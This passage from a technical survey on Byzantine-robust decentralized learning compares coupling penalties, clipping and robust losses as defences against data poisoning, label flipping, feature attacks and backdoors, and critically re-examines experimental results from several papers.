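Device 3 never moves by more than 0.5 because its only link is also capped. Device 2 is not limited in this way, and with ten false neighbours it moves most of the way to its result under squared coupling.

Link weights matter in the same way, since a link of weight a has a cap of aα. If the attacker raises the weight of the link 1–2 to 10, device 2 moves to 4.25, which is worse than the 3.40 it would reach under squared coupling. A device that accepts capped pulls therefore also needs a limit on the total weight of its links. A false link between honest devices does little harm. Two devices with true values of 0 and 10 learn 0.5 and 9.5 at α = 1, compared with 3.3 and 6.7 under squared coupling.

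### Total variation methods

The sum of the absolute differences over all links is the total variation of the parameters. *RSA* (2018) used penalties of this kind to protect a server from Byzantine workers, and Peng, Li and Ling (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, extended the method to graphs. Each honest device repeats the step

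new wᵢ = wᵢ − η( gᵢ + α Σⱼ sign(wᵢ − wⱼ) )

where gᵢ is the gradient on a small batch of its own data. The sign function returns 1 or −1 for each parameter separately. All that a neighbour's model can influence is which of the two it returns.

Peng and colleagues want the honest devices to agree on the best shared model w\*, the one that minimises their total loss. They prove that, without an attack, the penalised problem has exactly this solution if

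α ≥ √(h/λ₂) · G

where h is the number of honest devices, λ₂ belongs to the graph of honest devices alone, and G is the largest entry in any honest device's gradient at w\*. (The paper uses a singular value of the graph's incidence matrix, which equals √λ₂.) If devices 2 and 3 have labels 0 and 1 and no other neighbours, the condition requires α ≥ 1, which is also the lowest value at which they agree. On long chains the condition asks for too much. For 100 honest devices it requires α to be about 318 times G, although 50 times G is always enough.

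Byzantine devices then add an error. After many steps, the expected squared distance of the honest models from w\*, summed over devices, is at most a constant times

α² p Σᵢ bᵢ²

with p the number of parameters in a model and bᵢ the number of Byzantine neighbours of honest device i. The size of the false messages does not appear. Because each bᵢ is squared, four Byzantine links to one device count four times as much as one link to each of four devices. The theorem needs strongly convex losses (ones that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), gradients that change smoothly and have limited noise, a shrinking step size and a connected graph of honest devices. It does not need an honest majority in any neighbourhood. For the chain with a Byzantine device 1, the bound comes to slightly more than α², and the true error is α²/8.

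Together, the two results show that the method is weaker when honest devices have different data. Such devices have large gradients at w\*, so they need a large α to agree, and the error the attacker causes grows with α². Poor connections between honest devices raise the required α further.

Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses. *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (2022) proves convergence without assuming convexity for a related method, in which workers send a server only the signs of model differences. The proof does not cover communication graphs.

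In the 2020 experiments, 30 devices trained softmax regression on handwritten digits. Each pair had a link with probability 0.7, and three devices were Byzantine. Depending on the attack, these three sent models chosen to cancel the honest neighbours' models, models with 100 in every entry, or their own models multiplied by −4. Plain averaging failed under all three attacks. The capped method and two methods based on the trimmed mean withstood them, but the capped method was more accurate than the other two under the second and third attacks.

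A test with uneven data came closer to data poisoning. Three devices held each digit. The six devices that held all the images of 8 and 9 were Byzantine and sent copies of one honest device's model, which has the same effect as training on copies of that device's data. No method could exceed 80 per cent accuracy, because the honest devices had no images of 8 or 9. Plain averaging did well and the capped method almost matched it, while the trimmed-mean methods favoured the digit that nine devices now appeared to hold.

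Penalties on vectors can also cap the pull in different ways. Summing the absolute differences of all parameters, as above, caps each parameter's pull at α, so the whole pull can be as long as α√p. A penalty on the Euclidean length of the difference caps the length of the pull at α. A penalty on the largest difference pulls only on the parameter that differs most. Peng and colleagues set α to 0.0022, 0.2 and 0.9 for these penalties, respectively. The model has 7,840 parameters, so the first two settings allow pulls of almost the same length (0.0022 × √7,840 is 0.195). Accuracy was similar with all three penalties, but the honest models disagreed most under the third, which *RSA* also found uncompetitive.

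### Links that come and go

The same update works when the graph changes during training. The condition on α then uses each link's weight multiplied by the share of time it is active, so rare links need a larger α. Peng and colleagues tested links that were active in 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent of steps, and raised α from 0.01 to 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. Accuracy under the attack with 100 in every entry was almost the same as on the fixed graph, but the honest models agreed less closely.

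These settings give each link an average pull of at most 0.002, a fifth of the cap on the fixed graph. However, the attackers' links switched on as rarely as everyone else's. The experiments did not test an attacker that stayed connected, which could pull with the full 0.2 at every step, 100 times the average pull of an honest link.

The error bound for changing graphs is also weaker because it contains a term for honest neighbours that remains even when nobody attacks. *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that term with a shrinking step size, assuming that the active links are redrawn at random at every step. The remaining bound is again proportional to α² and to the sum of the squared numbers of Byzantine neighbours.

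### How much of the error is avoidable

When two neighbours almost agree, the sign function's output keeps flipping and their parameters jump back and forth, so a constant step size leaves an error even without attackers. Gradient noise from random batches adds a second error. Shrinking the step size removes both errors but slows training.

Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, correct for stochastic gradient noise in two versions of their method. In one, each device stores the latest gradient for every training example and uses the stored values to correct the gradient of each new batch. In the other, each device occasionally computes a full gradient as a reference. The error bound then no longer depends on the noise, and training approaches its final error at a geometric rate.

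They also prove that, for any method using this kind of penalised update, there are a network and honest losses for which an error of order α² p Σᵢ bᵢ² remains. Better handling of noise cannot bring the worst case below this, so a defender who wants a smaller guaranteed error has to lower α or reduce the number of poisoned links.

Their experiments used 100 devices, 20 of them Byzantine, and tested the methods on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. When each group of ten devices held a single class and the attackers sent copied models, the new methods and the 2020 method all came close to the 80 per cent accuracy limit, while the trimmed-mean methods failed.

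### Choosing the cap

Raising α lets devices cooperate more but also gives the attacker more influence. Peng and colleagues found that α = 0.02 worked better than 0.002 or 0.2 in the test with copied models. Hu and colleagues varied α in a least-squares problem with 20 devices, two of which sent reversed and enlarged models. The error was smallest at α = 0.5. At values up to 0.3, the honest devices disagreed and remained far from the solution, while at values above 1.3 they quickly agreed on a poor solution. Hu and colleagues advise treating the theoretical threshold as a baseline and tuning α by experiment.

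α is hard to tune without knowing the attack. In the 2020 experiments it ranged from 0.001 to 0.01 across attacks on the same data, and in 2023 it was 0.005 against random noise and 0.0001 against reversed models. A defender would have to choose one value in advance, so these accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic.

In the noisy version of the chain, all three devices have the same true parameter, the labels contain independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the attacker adds a very large perturbation to device 1's label. With absolute coupling and α = 1.3σ, the expected squared error is 0.66σ² for device 3 and 0.81σ² for device 2. Both are below the σ² each device would have alone, and neither depends on the size of the perturbation. Under squared coupling, device 3's error was 0.69σ² with the best α for a perturbation of 5σ, but for any fixed α the damage grows without limit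 as the perturbation grows. With a cap, the defender needs to know the size of the ordinary noise and the number of poisoned links, but not the size of the perturbation.

### Small lies at full strength

Lin, Li and Ling (2021) point out in *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that the sign function lets slightly altered messages bias the result considerably, which is a common objection to this coupling. A message 0.001 above a device's own parameter pulls as hard as one 1,000 above it. A Byzantine neighbour can therefore keep sending values just beyond its victim's current parameter and exert the full pull with messages that never look unusual.

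A poisoned device cannot do this, because it sends its true parameters, but a small false label still has more influence under the absolute penalty than under squared coupling. In the chain with α = 1, any false label M below 0.75 makes all three devices agree on M/3. Its leverage over both honest devices is therefore 1/3, compared with 0.25 and 0.125 under squared coupling. For device 3, the absolute penalty is worse than squared coupling until M reaches 2.

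Lin and colleagues propose a remedy for learning with a server. Each worker keeps a running pull for every parameter. At each step it adds a fraction of the difference between its model and the server's, clips the result to the range from −α to α, and sends it. A slight difference produces a slight pull at first, but if the difference persists, the pull builds up to the cap. The method solves the same penalised problem as before, so once training has settled, a poisoned worker that follows the protocol has the same influence. A Byzantine worker can send α straight away.

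The Huber penalty changes the problem itself. It squares small differences and grows linearly for larger ones. One version equals the squared penalty up to a difference of 0.5 and has slope 1 beyond it. With this version, devices 2 and 3 respond exactly as under squared coupling with α = 1 for labels up to 4/3, and stay at 0.33 and 0.17 for any larger label. Their combined shift is again at most 0.5, and small false labels no longer have an advantage. However, honest devices with different data no longer agree exactly.

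None of these penalties stops the simplest backdoor. In the earlier trigger example, no honest data counteract the attacker's pull on the second parameter, so all three devices still learn the false value of 5 for any α above zero. Capping the pull protects a parameter only if honest data pull it the other way.

### Uneven data and the Huber penalty

*Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026), the newest work on this trade-off, combines the Huber penalty with a server and compressed messages. The workers calculate the pulls themselves and upload changes to them. A Byzantine worker could send many small changes that add up to an enormous pull, so the server cuts each accumulated pull back to the cap. On a graph, each device calculates the pulls from the models it receives, so this step is unnecessary.

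Dong separates the error into two parts. For strongly convex losses, the part due to B Byzantine workers is at most proportional to α²B², measured as excess penalised loss, and compression does not increase it. The other part is a bias from the cap. If an honest worker's gradient at the best shared model is longer than α, the penalty cannot transmit all of it, and that worker's data get too little weight. When α is large enough for every honest worker, the bias disappears as the region where the penalty is quadratic shrinks. Otherwise some bias generally remains. A condition closely related to this requirement on α failed in all ten uneven data divisions that Dong checked.

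In the main experiment, ten honest and two Byzantine workers trained softmax regression on unevenly divided data (Dirichlet parameter 0.3). The Byzantine workers used the Min-Max attack, which moves their updates as far as possible from the honest average, but no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. This makes the malicious updates hard to distinguish from normal variation between honest workers. The table gives some of the test accuracies, in per cent, averaged over 20 runs. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

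| Method | Digits, no attack | Digits, Min-Max | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber penalty, partial updates | 88.6 | 88.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| Huber penalty, full updates | 88.7 | 86.0 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Euclidean-length penalty | 88.5 | 85.8 | 78.2 | 73.7 |
| Geometric median | 88.9 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.4 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 70.3 |
| Krum | 80.4 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

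Capped pulls lost far less accuracy than the trimmed mean or Krum, but the best result depended heavily on partial updates, in which all workers send the same selected part of their pulls each round. When Dong kept the same penalty but sent full updates, accuracy under attack fell by about 2.5 points on digits and 4.4 on clothing. With full updates, the Huber penalty was hardly better than the older length penalty, and the geometric median slightly outperformed both on clothing. The experiment did not include plain averaging. Attackers could also send different messages under different methods, so the attack was not equally strong against every method.

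### Clipping and discarding

One gradient step on the Huber penalty is the same as a round of clipped gossip. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for learning with a server, where centred clipping is equivalent to choosing the model that minimises the total Huber loss.

On a graph, the main difference is that the step size η scales a neighbour's pull in the coupled scheme but not in decentralised gradient descent. In decentralised gradient descent with clipping threshold τ and mixing weight E, a Byzantine neighbour can move a device by up to Eτ in every round, whatever η is, which is equivalent to a cap of α = Eτ/η in the coupled scheme. With E = 1/3 and τ = 0.1, a device in the chain's setting whose only neighbour is Byzantine ends up 0.17 from its label at η = 0.1 and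 1.67 from it at η = 0.01. A small clipping threshold can therefore give weak protection in a long run with small steps, unless the threshold is reduced along with the step size.

Wang and colleagues also calculate the error of clipping relative to the average of the honest updates. If a share δ of the updates is false and all of them pull in the same direction, the squared error is δ/(1 − 2δ) times the honest updates' mean squared distance from their average. This holds when δ is small enough and the clipping threshold is set from the spread of the honest updates. With one false update in ten, the error is about 35 per cent of the honest updates' root-mean-square distance from their average, even if the calculation starts from that average.

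They replace the straight part of the Huber loss with a flat one, so an update beyond the threshold has no pull. In their example with ten honest points around zero and nine false ones near (10, 10), the Huber rule settled on a biased point, while the new rule returned to the honest average. All their tests used a server, and they report better accuracy in most of them.

If the chain used this rule as its coupling penalty, quadratic up to a difference of 0.5 and constant beyond that, devices 2 and 3 would stay at 0 when M is 9. But if training starts with equal parameters, a false label just below 4/3 still shifts them by 0.33 and 0.17, the most any false label can shift them under the Huber penalty. The constant part therefore stops only attackers who use large false labels. It also cuts off honest devices with unusual data, whereas a cap would keep them connected.

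### Robust losses on each device

The defences so far act on the links between devices. Jung's textbook also considers robust local losses, which limit the effect of poisoned data at the device that holds them. Suppose device 1 has five readings, four of them 0 and one that an attacker has changed to 9. Minimising the squared error gives their average, 1.8. Minimising the absolute error gives their median, 0, so device 1 passes no error on to its neighbours.

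If all of a device's data are false, a robust loss cannot protect that device's model, but it can still limit the effect on other devices. Suppose every device uses a Huber loss that squares errors up to 1 and has slope 2 beyond that, and the coupling is squared again. Device 1's data can then pull with a strength of at most 2, so the honest devices shift by at most 1 in total, however large the label and however strong the coupling. At α = 1 the individual shifts are 0.67 and 0.33. Adding a link from device 1 to device 3 does not raise the total, because the limit applies per poisoned device, not per link.

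The protection works only if the poisoned device runs the agreed loss, so it does nothing against a Byzantine device. It also needs a limit on features, since a feature value of 10 multiplies the largest pull by 10. Softmax regression already has a loss of this kind, so a flipped label has a limited effect there.

Robust losses can also undermine capped coupling, because they limit how strongly an honest device's own data pull against its neighbours. Suppose an honest device with label 0 has three poisoned neighbours with label 9, joined by absolute coupling with α = 1. With squared local losses, the device settles at 1.5. With the Huber loss above, its own data pull with a strength of at most 2 against the neighbours' combined pull of 3, and it settles at 8.67. To prevent this, the largest pull of a device's own data has to exceed α times the number of poisoned neighbours it may have.

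## Comparing attacks at equal cost

A ranking of attacks means little until someone fixes what the attacker may spend and which harm counts. The costs come in different units:

- the number of devices the attacker controls, and whether it controls their software or only their data;
- the share of examples it alters;
- how far it moves each label or feature;
- the number and weight of the links it changes;
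- what it has to know;
- the chance that somebody detects it.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker needs to know. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, that some attackers need only their own device, while others must eavesdrop on honest updates. A few attacks work best if the attacker knows the aggregation rule.

Harm can mean lower average accuracy, damage to the worst-hit honest device, or the attacker's success on chosen inputs. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) classifies attackers by whether they want to disrupt the service or escape notice, whether they target particular inputs or all of them, and whether they care which wrong answer the model gives.

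The three-device chain shows how far the ranking depends on these choices. Suppose α = 1 and the attacker may change one number by one unit. The attacker can raise device 1's label, raise device 1's feature from 1 to 2, or add a link of weight 1 between devices 1 and 3. The table gives the resulting change in the honest devices' parameters, calculated directly, in two cases. Every correct label is 1 in the first case, and device 1's correct label is 5 in the second.

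| Change | Labels 1, 1, 1: device 2 | Device 3 | Labels 5, 1, 1: device 2 | Device 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label raised by 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Feature raised by 1 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Link 1–3 added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the devices' data agree, the label attack moves the honest devices most and the link has no effect. When the data differ, the feature attack has the largest combined effect across the honest devices, and the link has the largest effect on any one device.

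Even this overstates the damage from the feature attack, because in the second case the attack moves devices 2 and 3 towards their own correct value of 1, which reduces their error. No feature change of up to one unit would raise device 2's error by more than 0.11.

### Seven attacks on one system

*Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems* (Wang, 2025) tests seven attacks on a system for devices with different tasks. Six devices form two groups of three. In one experiment, the first group classified animals in CIFAR-10 photographs and the second classified vehicles. Each device keeps the last layers of its network private and shares the earlier ones. The system averages the shared layers within each group, then combines the groups with a rule that reduces conflicts between their updates.

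Wang kept the communication pattern and the training algorithm fixed, so the ranking of attacks applies only to this system. Six of the attacks targeted the same device in the animal group, and the seventh tampered with the step that combines the groups. Wang tried the patch attack at two sizes. The table gives the percentage change in the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision with the share of true cases it finds.

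| Attack | Poisoned device | Other two devices in its group |
|---|---|---|
| Random false labels | −93.2 | +0.3 |
| Cats labelled as dogs | −17.9 | slight gain |
| Patch on 9% of each image | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Patch on 64% of each image | −18.3 | +2.0 |
| Reversed updates | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Updates enlarged fivefold | −77.0 | −6.5 |
| Features altered to raise the loss | −11.7 | +4.9 |
| Combined update enlarged | no single device | about −26 for the whole group |

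Random labels ruined the scores of the device that held them but did not affect its neighbours, perhaps because the private layers absorbed the false labels. Reversed updates harmed the sender far less and its two neighbours far more. Random labels would therefore appear much more harmful than reversed updates in an average over all six devices, but less harmful in an average over only the honest ones. Only the attack on the combining step did much harm to the vehicle group, whose scores fell by about 20 per cent.

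The ranking of the attacks also changed with the data. In a second experiment, one group recognised attributes of faces and the other located facial landmarks. Enlarged updates reduced the honest members' performance by 12.2 per cent, and reversed updates reduced it by 7.7 per cent.

These attacks did not cost the same. Relabelling cats as dogs changes about a sixth of the device's labels, while the random attack changes all of them. Enlarging or reversing updates requires control of the device's software. The most harmful attack needs control of a step whose result all six devices receive, which Wang calls a single point of failure. A network in which each device aggregates for itself offers no such target. (Wang gives the factor in this attack as two in one place and describes a tripling in another.)

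Wang also had to weaken several attacks so that training would finish. Enlarging updates eightfold made training fail in round 9 of 15, and enlarging them tenfold did so in round 6. For an attacker who wants to deny service, stopping training is complete success, though Wang takes the failures as a sign that the system resists extreme updates. The feature attack, adapted from Sun, Cong and colleagues' search for harmful features, also crashed training at its original strength, so Wang reduced the changes and applied them to only eight batches of images. The modest figures for this attack therefore come from a weakened version.

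The small differences in the table are probably noise. Wang ran each attack once on each dataset. Under random labels, the losses of the three vehicle devices changed by between −22 and +15 per cent, with no common direction. The patch results also do not show whether the models learned a backdoor. The patch covered part of every training image, and all images kept their correct labels, so the patch was not associated with any particular class. Wang also reports no success rate for triggered inputs.

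### False labels and triggers on the same graph

*Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Donev, 2025) compared random label flipping with a backdoor. Sixteen devices, three of them malicious, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 300 rounds. To protect privacy, each device split its parameters into three parts and sent a different part to each of its three neighbours. The receiver averaged each incoming parameter with its own value for that parameter.

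The table shows results as percentages, for the case where every device has similar data. Norm clipping caps the length of a neighbour's update at a fixed maximum, while the adaptive version sets the maximum from past updates. Sentinel discards the parts of a neighbour's update that point in a different direction from the device's own update, then weights and rescales the rest.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, false labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
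|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 9.9 | 72.7 | 85.1 |
| Sentinel | 73.2 | 9.9 | 72.1 | 85.5 |
| Norm clipping | 57.3 | 54.3 | 57.1 | 20.8 |
| Adaptive norm clipping | 57.9 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 6.7 |

False labels greatly reduced average accuracy, while the backdoor reduced it by only 0.3 points. The backdoor was the more serious attack when measured by its success on chosen inputs. The choice of measure also determines whether norm clipping is worthwhile. Clipping lowers accuracy by nearly 16 points when there is no attack, so it makes sense as protection against the backdoor only if the triggered inputs matter a great deal.

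The collapse under false labels is suspicious. Guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy, and the results of three runs were almost identical. This suggests that the models failed completely, perhaps by giving every image the same class. Donev attributes the collapse only to the models' fragility to label noise. Thirteen of the sixteen devices had correct labels, and Peng and colleagues saw no comparable collapse when three devices in ten had reversed ones. The 63-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of the normal effect of label flipping. The share of images altered is also unclear for both attacks, so they may not have used equal numbers of false examples even though they used equal numbers of devices.

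*Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a wider set of attacks against DFL-Dual, a defence that clusters neighbours' models and builds up trust in them. The tests used ten devices with uneven data. The label attack replaces each class with the next one. In another attack, malicious devices craft a whole training set to make the resulting model perform as badly as possible on honest data. The table compares these two attacks by test accuracy, in per cent. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 89.8% on digits and 50.0% on photographs. Multi-Krum, as adapted here, keeps the models closest to the device's own.

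| Rule | Digits, simple classifier: labels | Digits: crafted data | Photographs, deep network: labels | Photographs: crafted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 15.4 | 56.1 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.8 | 15.6 | 25.1 | 11.7 |
| Median of each parameter | 44.8 | 47.7 | 34.9 | 15.7 |
| IOS | 1.0 | 42.2 | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| DFL-Dual | 89.0 | 89.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |

Neither attack is worse in general. On digits, flipped labels did more harm than crafted data under plain averaging. Under Multi-Krum, flipped labels did no harm, while crafted data did severe damage. On photographs, crafted data did more harm even under plain averaging. The 1.0 per cent accuracy under IOS is far below guessing, so the honest devices must have learned the attackers' labels. With the same classifier, however, IOS limited a backdoor attack to a success rate of 0.9 per cent when the attackers divided the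 trigger among themselves.

The backdoor results also show why success rates should be reported with clean accuracy. With a small convolutional network on digits, the divided trigger succeeded on 100 per cent of inputs under plain averaging, but clean accuracy was 9.8 per cent. That is the share of zeros in the test set, so the model presumably classified every digit as 0. A different backdoor, whose updates stayed within a range that is hard for filters to reject, succeeded on 85 per cent of inputs, but it is much better because clean accuracy was 95 per cent.

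### Whether feature poisoning is subtler

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) drew a firm conclusion about labels and features in *Federated Learning Under Attack*. They compared label flipping, feature poisoning and VagueGAN, an attack that uses a generative network to produce false training data. Their experiments used a server, so the results do not cover communication graphs. Ten clients trained a network to separate benign from malicious traffic in two collections of computer-network records, CIC and UNSW, and the attacker altered between 1 and 25 per cent of one client's data. For feature poisoning, the researchers used a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) to find the most influential feature, then changed that feature's values.

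They conclude that feature poisoning is subtle and effective because accuracy and the attack's success rate both stay high, whereas label flipping is easy to detect. The table gives some of their figures for CIC, in per cent.

| Share of the client's data altered | Label flipping: accuracy | Label flipping: success | Features: accuracy | Features: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
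| 4 | 94.9 | 5.4 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| 25 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 96.8 | 96.7 |

For label flipping, accuracy and success add up to about 100 in every row. The researchers measured success as accuracy on the test set with all labels flipped. With two classes, this swaps right and wrong answers, so even a subtle label-flipping attack could not score high on both measures.

For feature poisoning, Nowroozi and colleagues instead swapped feature values between the classes in the test data. The success rate then follows accuracy almost exactly, which suggests that it counts the altered records that the model still classifies correctly. If so, a high rate means that the attack failed, and the claim that feature poisoning is subtler depends on two incompatible definitions of success. The lower rates they report for their proposed defence, which trains on a random subset of features, would then mean that the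 attack succeeded more often against it.

The accuracies are hard to explain as effects of poisoning. Altering 1 per cent of one client's labels changes only a tenth of a per cent of all the training labels, yet accuracy fell from 96.8 to 4.3 per cent. Accuracy was back at 96.8 per cent when 3 per cent of the client's labels were altered, and at 3.2 per cent, which is exactly 100 minus 96.8, when 10 per cent were. Such figures would arise if the model gave every record the same class and sometimes switched to the other one. The clients' average loss without an attack is consistent with this, since it was 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes equal probability. On UNSW, accuracy was 90 per cent when a quarter of the client's features were poisoned, ten points higher than without an attack.

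VagueGAN lowered accuracy on CIC to 20 per cent by altering 1 per cent of the client's data. The researchers describe it as easy for the server to recognise, but they ran no detector. The feature attack was "subtle" only in that accuracy stayed high, and checking the distribution of the most influential feature might have exposed it before the server recognised VagueGAN.

### Attacker shares in laboratories and in use

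In these experiments the attacker controls one device in six, three in sixteen or one in ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues criticised such shares in 2021, when researchers studying attacks on server-based systems commonly assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25 per cent of devices. Google's keyboard app then had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have needed 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent.

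They tested much smaller shares of poisoned and Byzantine devices under plain averaging. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

| Data | No attack | 0.1% of devices with false data | 0.01% of devices with false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
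| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

This is close to a comparison at equal cost. Per device, false updates reduced accuracy by about 25 to 900 times as much as false data did. An attacker who can take over the software has little reason to poison data, so data poisoning matters mainly where attackers cannot do so. The researchers also found that limiting how much data each device may contribute defended effectively against data poisoning. For systems with up to a hundred participants, such as banks or hospitals, they found data poisoning completely ineffective even under plain averaging.

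Their conclusions cover attacks on general accuracy, not backdoors, and apply only partly to a graph. In a network of a million devices with three neighbours each, 1,000 poisoned devices can be neighbours of at most 3,000 honest ones, so average accuracy may hardly change. But each of those honest devices has a local contamination rate of at least 1/4, as high as in a small laboratory network. In Donev's graph, by contrast, three attackers can reach nine of the thirteen honest devices directly. Experiments that poison a large share of devices therefore exaggerate the average harm more than the harm to the worst-placed device.

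A large share of malicious participants is also more plausible in some networks than in others. An attacker needs to break into only one hospital to control a sixth of a six-hospital network, and in an open network may be able to register identities instead of capturing phones. Some tests still go well beyond either case, including one in which Sun and colleagues made eight of the ten devices malicious. DFL-Dual still reached 96.0 per cent accuracy on digits under label flipping, but the results don't include the accuracy of the two honest devices training alone, so the benefit of cooperating with so many malicious devices is unknown.

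### The comparison nobody has run

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues partly meets the need for common test conditions. They argue that researchers usually test defences in isolation, against few attacks and with inconsistent settings, and they provide shared code for 15 attacks and 17 defences. Eight of the attacks falsify updates, two falsify data and five do both. The benchmark assumes a server, so it has no links to attack. The two attacks that falsify only data are label flipping and a backdoor that also changes labels. Wang's experiments include attacks on both labels and features, but not on links.

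None of these studies compares attacks on labels, features and links at equal cost on the same graph. Jung sets this comparison as an exercise for coupled linear models. The comparison would need one graph, one dataset and one training rule, with the attacker controlling the same devices each time. The attacks could be made comparable by making each as strong as possible while a given check flags it no more often than it flags honest devices. Experimenters would then have to repeat the test at several coupling strengths and on both similar and uneven data, because the ranking of the attacks depends on coupling strength and data similarity.
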